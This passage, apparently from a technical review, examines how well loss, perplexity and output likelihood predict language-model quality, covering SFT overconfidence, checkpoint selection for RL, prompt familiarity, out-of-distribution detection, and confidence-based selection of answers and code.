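Pass@k needs tasks whose answers a program can check. For open-ended tasks, *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a base model can tell a good response from one with a deliberate flaw. The paper reports a correlation above 0.9 between this measure and performance after further training. It also uses the measure to find small models that outperformed larger ones after RL.

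### Overconfidence during supervised fine-tuning

Developers usually train on the same examples several times during SFT, which raises a separate question about loss. In *Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute*, Chen, Raventós and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 12,000 MATH problems to give answers without showing any working. They tested it on 500 other problems after each pass.

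| Passes | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% |

With more training, the model's success rate rose when it had one attempt per problem but fell sharply when it had many. The two rates can move in opposite directions only when they are averaged over several problems. On a single problem, if the model gives the correct answers a total probability p, the chance that at least one of N attempts is correct (pass@N) is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This always rises with p, so a change that improves the result for one attempt also improves it for many.

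Suppose a test has two problems. One model always gives the correct answer to the first and the same wrong answer to the second, so it scores 50% however many times it tries. Another model gives each correct answer a probability of 10%, so its pass@1 is 10% but its pass@256 is almost 100%. The fine-tuned Llama model became more like the first model. It gave its most likely answers higher and higher probabilities, although only a small share of the high-probability answers were correct.

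In this example, held-out loss would have favoured the other model over the overconfident one. The overconfident model gives one of the correct answers a probability of zero, so its loss on the correct answers is infinite, compared with 2.3 nats per answer for the other model. The risk is in continuing to lower the training loss and judging the result by pass@1.

Chen, Raventós and colleagues found that easy examples contributed most to the problem. Near the end of the first pass, further training on the easiest ones already worsened results when the model was given many attempts. They instead trained the model to maximize the probability of at least one success in N attempts. With N = 256, an answer with a probability of 5% is almost certain to appear, so making it more probable barely improves the objective. This method improved results on MATH and on MiniF2F, a benchmark of formal proofs.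 TailSFT similarly skips examples whose loss has already fallen the most.

### Predicting RL results from fine-tuned checkpoints

Overconfident models are a poor starting point for RL because RL learns from differences between a model's attempts. In industry, one team often handles SFT and another handles RL, and the SFT team naturally hands over its highest-scoring checkpoint. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, found that this checkpoint can be the wrong choice for RL. They trained hundreds of models, using more than a million GPU hours, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

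In one comparison, eight passes through the SFT examples gave a better score before RL than two passes did, but a visibly worse score after RL. Training on the shortest examples also raised scores quickly during SFT, but the resulting models gained less from RL than models trained on random examples. For Qwen3-4B, SFT greatly raised the score before RL but did not improve the final score, and too many passes made the final score worse.

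The table gives the rank correlation between several measures taken after SFT and pass@1 after RL. Kang and colleagues reversed the sign for loss, so a higher number means a better predictor for every measure.

| What varied in SFT | Measure after SFT | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-NeMo-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and passes | pass@1 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| Number of examples and passes | Held-out loss | 0.94 | 0.90 |
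| Number of examples and passes | pass@64 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | pass@1 | 0.69 | 0.70 |
| Choice of examples | pass@64 | 0.94 | 0.98 |

Held-out loss predicted results well because it revealed overfitting that did not show up in pass@1. With more passes, the loss on new solutions eventually rose sharply while pass@1 was still improving. The models with the sharpest rise gained the least from RL.

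The lower half of the table omits held-out loss because Kang and colleagues considered it unusable there. As with pretraining corpora, the loss also depends on how closely the validation text resembles the training examples. Pass@64 avoids this problem but takes far more compute, since the model must generate at least 64 long solutions to every problem. Kang and colleagues suggest using loss to discard checkpoints with both a high loss and a low score, and pass@64 to rank the rest.

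The study covers only mathematics and one RL algorithm, and reports each model's best result from several RL runs, which could favour models whose results vary more between runs. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) describes another study that also linked overtrained checkpoints to poor RL results. It recommends screening checkpoints for low output diversity before RL.

### One recipe and several model families

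Many companies stop after supervised fine-tuning. Baseten, which builds fine-tuned models with its customers, compared validation loss with quality on four customer tasks. Its report, *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge, 2026), covers 224 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which differed in learning rate, batch size and whether training updated all the weights or only a small set of added ones. GPT-5.5 graded the outputs by criteria that each customer had approved.

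With the model, the task and the type of fine-tuning held fixed, lower loss went with higher quality. The rank correlations were between −0.38 and −0.88 for the four combinations of model and type of fine-tuning. Kang and colleagues, by contrast, saw scores rise along with held-out loss. The models here went through the examples only once and so had little chance to overfit, which may explain the difference. In a separate test with more training, validation loss began to rise after about two passes through the examples, judged quality did not improve, and the models became worse at following general instructions.

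The company's training data also made loss more likely to predict the evaluation results. A model had written the examples and revised them until they passed the same evaluation that later graded the fine-tuned models. The better a fine-tuned model predicted these examples, the more closely its outputs were likely to match the judge's criteria. Loss would probably predict results less well if the data contained errors or several acceptable styles.

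Loss was a much weaker predictor across model families. O'Neill and colleagues tested nine Qwen and Llama models before fine-tuning and found that lower loss went with higher quality within each family, but the correlation between loss and quality was only −0.35 when they pooled the two. On agentic tasks, Llama models had lower loss than Qwen models of similar size but received lower grades. The families' different tokenizers could explain part of this mismatch.

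### Why training can raise perplexity and improve answers

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, including their mistakes. RL and preference training, which rewards the kinds of answers people prefer, change that goal. With a penalty of strength β for moving away from the base model, the best possible result of RL has the form

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

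Reinforcement learning makes answers with a high reward more probable, and the others must become less probable because probabilities sum to one. If ordinary text contains many answers that would earn a low reward, the loss on that text rises.

In the earlier forum example, 70% of the answers are correct. If the questions are yes-or-no, a model that matches the forum exactly has a perplexity of 1.84 on its answers. If RL then gives a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, with β = 0.25, the formula raises the probability of the correct answer from 70% to 99.2%. The model's perplexity on the forum's answers also rises, to 4.3, because 30% of those answers are wrong and the model now gives them very little probability.

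RL can also sharpen a model's probabilities, much as a lower temperature does, which raises perplexity without changing the most likely answer. Suppose people continue a sentence in three ways, with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a model assigns the same probabilities. Squaring these and rescaling them gives 78%, 20% and 2%, and raises the perplexity from 2.45 to 2.77. Shen and colleagues found that RL sharpened their chess models in roughly this way on average, though raising the probabilities to a single power fitted the changes only moderately well. On hard puzzles, RL sometimes raised the probability of correct moves that had been very unlikely, and sometimes reinforced wrong ones.

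Further training can also raise perplexity by damaging what the model knows. Springer and colleagues treat a rise in perplexity on web text after fine-tuning as a possible sign of such damage. But perplexity can also rise because the training deliberately changed the model's answers, so a developer also needs to test abilities that the training did not target. In six such tests by Bansal and colleagues, SFT on mathematics lowered the average score by 4 to 8 points, while RL left it almost unchanged.

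### When lower loss led to a better finished model

The positive and negative findings differ mainly in what the researchers varied. Shen and colleagues varied model size and the amount of training while keeping the objective and text source the same. These choices produce large differences in loss that reflect real differences in ability. Zeng and colleagues kept model size fixed and varied the objective, text sources and learning rate, which left small differences in loss and apparently larger ones in how well the models responded to fine-tuning.

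How well loss predicts quality also depends on whether another stage of training follows the loss measurement. The Baseten models also differed in learning rate, but the researchers measured loss and quality at the same point, whereas Zeng and colleagues measured loss before fine-tuning and quality after it. Loss depends only on a model's current predictions, and two models with similar predictions can change very differently when further training updates their weights.

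This may also be why long pretraining hurt OLMo-1B but not the mathematics model of Shen and colleagues, which had the same number of parameters. The mathematics model was trained on at most 200 tokens per parameter, less than a tenth of the amount at which OLMo-1B became fragile. The two studies also used different kinds of further training, and nobody has yet tested whether RL harms a heavily overtrained model as much as SFT does.

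## Whether models do better on prompts and answers that resemble their training data

Perplexity can be used to compare texts under a single model as well as to compare models. A text tends to have low perplexity if it resembles the model's training data, so researchers use perplexity as a measure of how familiar a text is. The measure is imperfect, because a repetitive text has low perplexity even if the training data contained nothing like it.

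### The wording of prompts

Small changes in wording can greatly change a model's results. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (2024) tested Meta's Llama-2-70B-chat on 11 paraphrases of each prompt. The average score was 29.2, compared with 54.9 for the best paraphrase of each prompt and 9.4 for the worst. Some of this range is due to chance, because the best and worst paraphrases were selected separately for each prompt.

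Gonen, Iyer and colleagues proposed in *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation* (2022) that a model's familiarity with a prompt explains part of such differences. They first searched the training data of OPT, another Meta model, for 108 prompts that asked for the topic of a news article. Only 9 occurred there word for word, so they used perplexity to estimate familiarity instead. For each task, they wrote 4 to 13 prompts by hand, then expanded the set to about 100 or more by having GPT-3 paraphrase prompts and by translating prompts into other languages and back. They measured perplexity over the whole prompt, including the text to classify but not the answer.

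The table shows the rank correlation between perplexity and accuracy for the largest OPT model and for Bloom, a multilingual model of similar size. A negative correlation supports the hypothesis. The gain, in percentage points, is the accuracy of the three lowest-perplexity prompts minus that of the handwritten prompts.

| Task | Correlation (OPT / Bloom) | Gain (OPT / Bloom) |
|---|---|---|
| AG News (news topics) | −0.81 / −0.44 | 6.5 / −12.5 |
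| Newspop (news topics) | −0.18 / −0.51 | 10.2 / 10.0 |
| DBpedia (other topics) | −0.42 / −0.21 | −5.7 / 1.0 |
| Emotion | −0.32 / −0.55 | −1.1 / 3.6 |
| CoLA (grammaticality) | −0.02 / −0.26 | 3.1 / 3.6 |
| IMDB (film reviews) | 0.20 / −0.14 | 1.4 / 2.5 |
| Offensive tweets | 0.23 / −0.03 | −2.3 / 7.8 |

Low-perplexity prompts beat the handwritten prompts by an average of 1.8 points for OPT and 2.3 for Bloom, and beat the average of all prompts by about 5 and 6 points. The handwritten prompts were harder to beat because they already worked better than most of the paraphrases. Choosing prompts by perplexity is therefore most useful for sorting a large set of automatic paraphrases, and it needs no labelled examples.

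Perplexity leaves much of the variation in performance between prompts unexplained. On average, OPT and Bloom shared 7.1 of their ten lowest-perplexity prompts for a task, but only 3.1 of their ten most accurate ones. Formatting contributed to the correlation. In a word translation task, prompts with quotation marks around the words had lower perplexity and better results, and the correlation was weaker among those prompts alone.

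*Monotonic Paraphrasing Improves Generalization of Language Model Prompting* (2024) applied the idea to rewriting prompts. A program writes a paraphrase token by token, keeping its perplexity low by combining the probabilities of a paraphrasing model with those of the model that will do the task. Sampling paraphrases at random and keeping the one with the lowest perplexity took about 50 samples to match this method.

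Newer evidence comes from word frequency. In *Adam's Law*, Lu, Z.L. and colleagues (2026) scored sentences by the geometric mean of their words' frequencies. If each frequency is a word's share of a corpus, this score is the reciprocal of the sentence's perplexity under a model that ignores context. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite GSM8K problems with simpler words and with more obscure ones, and kept 738 pairs that three annotators all judged to have the same meaning.

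| Model | Accuracy with rare words | Accuracy with common words |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.6% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 60.7% | 68.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 88.8% |

Lu and colleagues report that whenever a model solved a problem written with rare words, it also solved the version with common words. Each model solved about 60 more problems with the common wording, a result too one-sided to be chance. But the experiment compared deliberately simple wording with deliberately obscure wording, so rewriting an ordinary question in simpler words would probably help less.

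Rewording a prompt can also help for reasons other than making it more familiar to the model. *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection* (2026) changed the vocabulary, syntax or word forms of prompts for 120 tasks and tested five chat models. Some changes improved results even after the analysis controlled for the prompts' similarity to training data.

### Familiar code

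If familiar instructions help, models might also edit familiar code more reliably. Borg, Tornhill and colleagues tested this in *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026) using refactoring (improving a program's design without changing what it does). They had some reason to expect a link because earlier research had found buggy code less predictable than correct code.

Five open models with about 20 to 30 billion parameters refactored 5,000 Python programs from programming competitions. A refactoring failed if the new program no longer passed the original's tests. Besides perplexity, the researchers measured each program's CodeHealth, a score from 1 to 10 that is lower for code that people find hard to follow, such as code with deeply nested conditions. Qwen3-Coder broke 19% of the programs that scored at least 9 and 28% of the others. Gemma 3 broke 44% and 59%. Claude Sonnet 4.5, tested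 on 1,000 programs, broke 13% and 16%, a difference that could be due to chance.

Perplexity was almost unrelated to CodeHealth and predicted failed refactorings poorly. For each open model, Borg and colleagues fitted a small decision tree to perplexity, CodeHealth and the number of lines. Given one failed and one successful refactoring, the trees assigned the higher risk to the failed one only 54% to 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. CodeHealth had 1.4 to 7 times as much weight as perplexity in these trees, but even with all three measures a developer could hardly tell which programs a model would break. Two of the four researchers work for CodeScene, the company behind CodeHealth. Borg and colleagues suggest that averaging perplexity over a whole file hides the few confusing places, and that perplexity might be more useful for smaller pieces of code.

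Perplexity also differs between programming languages. In *The Fools are Certain; the Wise are Doubtful*, Kotti, Dritsa and colleagues (2025) measured it with 18 models on 2,254 files in 14 languages. Shell scripts had the highest median perplexity for every model, while Java was always among the three lowest. Kotti and colleagues suggest that teams review generated code in high-perplexity languages more strictly.

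The study did not test whether generated code worked, so it can't directly support that advice. Its ranking may also reflect the languages themselves, because perplexity depends partly on the entropy of the text, which can differ between languages. Strongly typed languages tended to have lower perplexity, perhaps because declared types leave fewer valid ways to continue a line. Languages with a larger share of LLaMA's training projects also tended to have lower perplexity, but the rank correlation of −0.44 was not statistically significant with only 14 languages.

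### Probable and improbable answers

The familiarity of the correct answer can matter more than that of the prompt. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) showed this with tasks that follow a fixed procedure, such as decoding the rot-13 cipher by moving every letter back 13 places in the alphabet. The procedure is the same whether the decoded sentence is ordinary or strange. The researchers used GPT-2 to estimate how probable each correct answer was as English text, without the prompt, and then compared GPT-4's accuracy on probable and improbable answers.

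| Task | Probable answer | Improbable answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Reversing the order of words | 97% | 53% |
| Translating from Pig Latin | 83% | 28% |
| Swapping each article with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Joining the first letters of words | 76% | 67% |

The probability of the input had a smaller effect. GPT-4 correctly encoded 21% of probable sentences in rot-13 and 11% of improbable ones.

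Common tasks were also easier than rare ones of equal complexity. GPT-4 decoded 82% of sentences when each letter had been shifted one place in the alphabet and 76% when the shift was three places, but only 2% when it was two, which is much rarer online. It sorted 80% of word lists correctly into alphabetical order and 32% into reverse order. It sorted 82% of number lists correctly into ascending order and 80% into descending order, which are about equally common in web text.

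McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on a preview version of o1, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning to reason before it answers. Task frequency had a much smaller effect on o1. GPT-4 had scored 3% at joining the second letters of words instead of the first, while o1 scored 99.9%. But o1's accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 92% for the most probable answers to 47% for the least probable. That gap is about as wide as GPT-4's, though o1 was much more accurate overall.

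Later models are much stronger than o1 and may make too few errors on such tasks to show a difference in accuracy between the common and rare versions. The length of their reasoning can still differ. With acronyms, o1 was almost equally accurate on both versions but used far more tokens on the rare one.

A model can reason correctly and still answer with a real word when the correct output is a meaningless string. *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025) gives an example in which GPT-4o was asked to decode a cipher with a shift of three. Its reasoning was correct, but its final answer began with the real word "ranker" instead of the meaningless "rakibo".

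### Why a familiar answer can be wrong

McCoy and colleagues explain these errors with Bayes' rule:

P(answer | input) ∝ P(answer) × P(input | answer)

The first factor is the probability of the answer as text, and the second measures how well the answer fits the input. Suppose "own" is 1,000 times as probable as "owl" in a sentence, but the cipher text decodes to "owl". If the model's decoding favours "owl" by 10,000 to 1, the model gives "owl" a probability of 91%. If a less reliable decoding favours "owl" by only 100 to 1, the model gives "own" a probability of 91%.

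The researchers tested this by changing one word in each sentence to a similar but unlikely one. GPT-4 turned "a bridge of their owl" into "a bridge of their own", and overall it wrote the likely word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode text shifted by ten letters, and some of its attempts were famous quotations unrelated to the input, such as the beginning of Hamlet's soliloquy.

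Perplexity can also favor wrong answers to questions of fact if a misconception is common. Suppose 90% of the texts that answer a question repeat the misconception and 10% give the correct answer. For one-token answers, a model that reproduces these frequencies exactly has a perplexity of 1.11 on the misconception and 10 on the truth. Familiarity is evidence of correctness only if people write the correct answer more often than the wrong ones. A new discovery or an unusual but valid solution will look unfamiliar even though it is correct.

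Models can therefore be more accurate when the correct answer is familiar, but they can also give familiar answers that are wrong. It is a separate question whether the probability a model assigns to its own answer, given the prompt, indicates that the answer is correct.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

If models are less reliable on unfamiliar inputs, a program could try to detect such inputs and withhold the output. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) tested whether perplexity is suitable for this. They fine-tuned PEGASUS, a summarisation model from Google, on BBC news articles and applied it to texts from other sources. Crowd workers rated 100 summaries from each source on a scale of 1 to 5.

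The researchers compared the ratings with the perplexity of each summary given its document. They used Kendall's rank correlation:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

A positive value in the table means that summaries with lower perplexity, or a lower distance score, tended to get higher ratings.

| Source | Average rating | Perplexity | Distance score | Both combined |
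|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBC articles (training source) | 3.5 | 0.256 | 0.053 | 0.250 |
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 3.1 | 0.186 | 0.177 | 0.350 |
| Reddit stories | 2.3 | 0.081 | 0.214 | 0.168 |
| Chat dialogues | 1.9 | 0.068 | 0.314 | 0.237 |
| All sources together | – | 0.300 | 0.385 | 0.415 |

Ignoring ties, a correlation of 0.256 means that the summary with lower perplexity got the higher rating in 63% of pairs. At 0.068, the share is 53%, barely above the 50% expected by chance. With 100 summaries per source, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.07, so the drop between the two is about two standard errors of the difference. The steady decline across the four sources makes chance a less likely explanation.

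The distance score predicted the ratings of the dialogue summaries fairly well, so the ratings varied enough to be predictable even though the summaries were mostly poor. A separate model that checked whether the document supported the summary was also less reliable on dialogues, where its correlation was 0.132, compared with 0.337 on BBC articles.

When all the sources are combined, perplexity has a correlation of 0.300, higher than on any single source, because the combined figure also reflects differences in average quality between sources. A developer who tested perplexity only on the combined data could wrongly conclude that it works on dialogues too.

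The decline was smaller in English-to-French translation, where quality was scored with an automatic metric. The correlation was 0.31 to 0.39 on news and legal text, and 0.22 to 0.23 on medical and computing texts, film subtitles and the Koran. On Reddit comments it was still 0.34.

Perplexity was also poor at detecting that a document came from a new source. Summaries from the new source, CNN and the Daily Mail, had higher perplexity than BBC summaries in only 42% of pairs, which is worse than guessing. The model sometimes summarised CNN articles with the stock sentence "All images are copyrighted".

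Ren and colleagues therefore developed a distance score based on the model's internal representations:

1. The program averages the representations of all the tokens in a text, which gives one vector z.
2. It does the same for the training examples and calculates the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of their vectors.
3. It computes the Mahalanobis distance, MD(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ), which measures how far z is from the training examples relative to their usual spread in each direction.
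4. It computes a second distance in the same way from a broad collection of web text, MD₀(z).
5. The score is the relative distance, MD(z) − MD₀(z). A positive score means that the text is closer to general web text than to the training examples.

Suppose the vectors have one dimension, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for the training data, and a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 3 for web text. A text at 0.5 has a distance of 0.25 from the training data and 0.69 from web text. Its score is the first distance minus the second, or −0.44. A text at 4 has distances of 16 and 0.11, so its score is 15.9. The subtraction removes the effect of features that make a text unusual by any standard, since these raise both distances.

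The score can use the vectors of the documents or of the summaries. With the summaries' vectors, it was higher for the CNN or Daily Mail text in 96% of pairs, and for the dialogue in 99.8%. But it was almost unrelated to quality on BBC articles, where perplexity was most useful. The researchers combined the two measures by ranking all outputs on each and adding the percentile ranks. At almost every cutoff, withholding the outputs with the worst combined rank left better summaries than withholding those that ranked worst on either measure alone.

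Text from a new source can still resemble the training data. In the translation experiment, the legal documents came from a different collection, but the distance score did not flag them as unfamiliar. They shared much of their vocabulary with the training data, and the model translated them better than any other set.

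## Whether a model's probability for its own answer shows that it is correct

Researchers can check answers to mathematics problems, programming tasks and factual questions, so they can test directly whether a model's more probable answers are more often correct. Developers would like to use these probabilities to pick one of several sampled answers to the same question, and to decide which answers to a large set of questions a person should check.

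### Total and average likelihood

Output likelihood comes in two versions. With p₁ to pₙ as the probabilities of the answer's tokens,

Total likelihood = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Average likelihood = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n) = 1 / perplexity

They can rank the same two answers differently.

| Answer | Tokens | Probability of each token | Total likelihood | Average likelihood | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
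| A | 3 | 0.6 | 0.216 | 0.60 | 1.67 |
| B | 20 | 0.9 | 0.122 | 0.90 | 1.11 |

Answer A has the higher total and answer B the higher average. Averaging removes the total's bias towards short answers, but it does not account for longer answers having more places where an error can occur. The total gives the probability that the model writes that exact string, and the average describes the probability of a typical token in it, so neither is the probability that the answer is correct.

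### Measuring how well a score separates right from wrong

The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. If two correct answers score 0.9 and 0.6 and two wrong ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the correct answer scores higher in three of the four pairs of one correct and one wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75.

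AUROC depends on whether the correct and incorrect answers being compared come from the same question. Suppose a model gives all its answers to an easy question a score of 0.9 and is right 90% of the time, and gives all its answers to a hard question a score of 0.5 and is right 10% of the time. Over both questions together, the AUROC is 0.90, counting ties as half. Within each question it is 0.5. This score would help to decide which question to check, but not to choose among answers to the same question.

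Calibration, or how closely a model's probabilities match its accuracy, is separate from how well those probabilities distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Researchers often measure calibration with the expected calibration error, which groups answers by the probability the model gave them and averages the gap between that probability and the share that are correct. A model that gives every answer a probability of 70% and is right 70% of the time has no calibration error, but its AUROC is 0.5, the same as chance.

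### Choosing among answers to mathematics problems

*Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty* (Kang, Zhao and Song, 2025) tested perplexity on MATH problems, sampling 64 responses to each with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Perplexity did not clearly separate correct responses from wrong ones, and it tended to be lowest for responses that never reached an answer, often because they repeated themselves or stopped early.

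They proposed a different score, self-certainty. Perplexity uses only the probability of the token the model wrote, whereas self-certainty measures how far the model's distribution over the whole vocabulary is from uniform. For each token it is

−(1/V) × Σ ln(V × pⱼ)

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary and pⱼ is the probability of token j. The score of an answer is the average over its tokens.

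With 64 samples per MATH problem, the answer with the highest self-certainty was correct 56.7% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the first usable answer. Choosing the most common answer, which is called majority voting or self-consistency, did better, at 63.4%. Kang, Zhao and Song combined the two methods by giving more votes to answers that ranked higher in self-certainty, which reached 64.1%. Averaged over four benchmarks, the combination beat majority voting by only about 0.4 percentage points, even with the vote weighting that worked best on those same benchmarks.

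Voting has an advantage because a model can reach the same answer through different solutions. Suppose it reaches 12 by three solutions, each with a probability of 4%, and 15 by a single solution with a probability of 6%. The most probable solution gives 15, although the model is twice as likely to answer 12. Counting votes estimates the total probability of each answer, but with 64 samples, an estimate of 12% has a standard error of 4 percentage points.

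*A Theoretical Study on Bridging Internal Probability and Self-Consistency for LLM Reasoning* (Zhou, Tan and colleagues, 2025) adds up the probabilities of the distinct solutions that lead to each answer instead of counting the solutions. The sum can be accurate after a few samples if the sampled solutions account for most of the answer's probability. This advantage fades when every solution has a tiny probability, so the method also discards the least probable solutions. The table gives the method's accuracy with the 7-billion-parameter InternLM2-Math-Plus.

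| Benchmark | Most probable solution | Majority vote | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 47.0% | 50.6% | 52.0% |
| MathOdyssey | 27.4% | 28.3% | 31.6% |
| OlympiadBench | 7.3% | 11.1% | 11.1% |
| AIME | 6.0% | 9.4% | 9.7% |

The combined method also matched the best voting result with at most half as many samples. Probability can thus improve voting, but alone it was a worse guide to correctness than voting.

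The probability score was also badly calibrated, with a calibration error of 49 points on MATH and 89 on AIME. If the model was overconfident throughout, its average confidence is its accuracy plus the calibration error, or 94% to 96% on all four benchmarks. The model was nearly as confident on AIME, where it got 6% right, as on MATH, where it got 47% right. A value this high must be close to a per-token average, because the total likelihood of a long solution is almost zero.

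### Confidence and the length of the reasoning

DeepConf, a method from Meta AI and the University of California, San Diego, applies the idea to models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines the confidence at each position as the average negative log-probability of the k most probable tokens. This number is high when one token has most of the probability, because the others then have very small probabilities. With k = 2, for example, it is 2.3 if the two tokens have probabilities of 99% and 1%, and 0.7 if each has 50%. Like self-certainty, it doesn't depend on which token the model wrote.

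The researchers drew 512 reasoning traces per problem and compared several ways of voting. The last column gives the results of voting among only the 10% of traces with the highest average confidence over their final 2,048 tokens.

| Model and competition | Single trace | Majority vote | Vote weighted by average confidence | Most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-8B, HMMT 2025 | 58.1% | 69.6% | 69.9% | 83.9% |
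| DeepSeek-8B, AIME 2025 | 76.9% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 87.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 80.6% | 85.3% | 85.7% | 89.4% |
| Qwen3-32B, BRUMO 2025 | 78.0% | 93.3% | 93.3% | 91.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, AIME 2025 | 91.8% | 97.0% | 97.1% | 99.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, HMMT 2025 | 78.9% | 92.9% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

Weighting votes by average confidence changed almost nothing, probably because the averages differ little between traces. Filtering helped in 11 of the 14 model-test combinations that Fu and colleagues list, and the average gain over all 14 was about 2 points. The individual gains are uncertain because HMMT has 30 problems and even the largest gain amounts to about four of them. Fu and colleagues attribute the losses to models that were confident in wrong reasoning.

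A second version of DeepConf saves computation by stopping a trace as soon as its average confidence over a 2,048-token window falls below a threshold. In its stricter setting, this version generated 44% to 85% fewer tokens than majority voting on the four mathematics competitions, usually with similar or better accuracy.

Mallappa (2026), in *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, questions what the windowed score measures. She used a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model to sample 16 traces for each of 500 problems and calculated the AUROC within each problem.

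| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest confidence in any 2,048-token window | 0.585 | 0.625 |
| Length of the trace, shorter being better | 0.715 | 0.636 |
| Lowest windowed confidence, after removing the effect of length | 0.486 | 0.520 |

Wrong traces tend to be longer, and a longer trace has more chances to contain a window of low confidence. This effect of length is strong because confidence drifts slowly, so averaging over 2,048 tokens doesn't smooth the drift away. When Mallappa extended the measured part of a MATH500 trace from 2,048 to 6,144 tokens, its lowest windowed confidence fell by 0.74. With the same values shuffled into a random order, it fell by only 0.15.

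With the effect of length removed, the windowed score did no better than chance. Filtering votes by confidence didn't consistently improve accuracy either. This test used one small model, and only 31 of the MATH500 problems had both right and wrong answers to compare. Fu and colleagues used larger models and harder problems, but their main baseline was majority voting, so their results don't show how much of the gain they would have got by keeping the shortest traces.

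### Sampling that favours probable answers

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, provide the strongest evidence that probable answers tend to be correct. They raise the probability of every complete output to a power α and sample from the result:

new probability ∝ (old probability)^α

Raising probabilities to the power α = 4 makes an output that was twice as probable as another 16 times as probable. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect on each token separately, but it does not give the same distribution. Suppose one opening step leads to a single solution with a probability of 40%, and another leads to two solutions with probabilities of 30% each. Low-temperature sampling raises the opening steps' probabilities, 40% and 60%, to the fourth power, so it chooses the first step only 16% of the time. Raising the probabilities of complete solutions to the fourth power chooses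 that step 61% of the time, because it leads to the most probable solution.

No program can list every possible output, so Karan and Du approximate the distribution:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens at a low temperature.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program keeps the new version with a probability that depends on how likely the two versions are under the model, corrected for how easily each could arise from the other.
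4. After ten such attempts, the model writes the next block.

The table shows the accuracy of a single answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before and after reinforcement learning on MATH.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

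Lowering the temperature produced about three quarters of the gain on MATH500. Power sampling still beat low-temperature sampling for all three models on each of these three benchmarks, so the additional gain is unlikely to be luck. Power sampling needed about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Accuracy was highest at α = 4, and Karan and Du caution that simply maximising likelihood is not necessarily best for reasoning.

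Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Power Sampling for LLM Reasoning*, show exactly when a higher power helps. If P is the probability of a correct answer to a particular question, then

dP/dα = P × (1 − P) × δ

where δ is the average log-likelihood of the correct outputs minus that of the wrong ones, both under the current distribution. Sharpening therefore helps as long as correct outputs are the more probable ones on average. This can change as α grows. Suppose a model has two correct outputs with probabilities of 25% each, one wrong output with 30%, and 20 other wrong outputs with 1% each.

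| α | Probability of a correct answer |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 4 | 49% |
| 16 | 10% |

When a model's most probable output is wrong, moderate sharpening removes the many improbable errors, but strong sharpening leaves only that wrong output. On 20 problems from MATH500, Xiao and colleagues found that the best sharpening power, α, varied from one problem to the next. With α = 4 for every problem, the average score was 17 points lower than with the best of five tested values for each. Their method adjusts α for each problem, using agreement between sampled answers as a substitute for knowing which ones are correct.

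### Generated code

Programs are a harder case because one wrong character can make a long, otherwise predictable output fail. In *Functional Entropy*, Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) had five models write one program for each of 1,055 Python problems and compared several scores with the unit test results. The table gives the AUROC across problems.

| Score | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini |
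|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Lowest token probability | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Agreement with ten other samples | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

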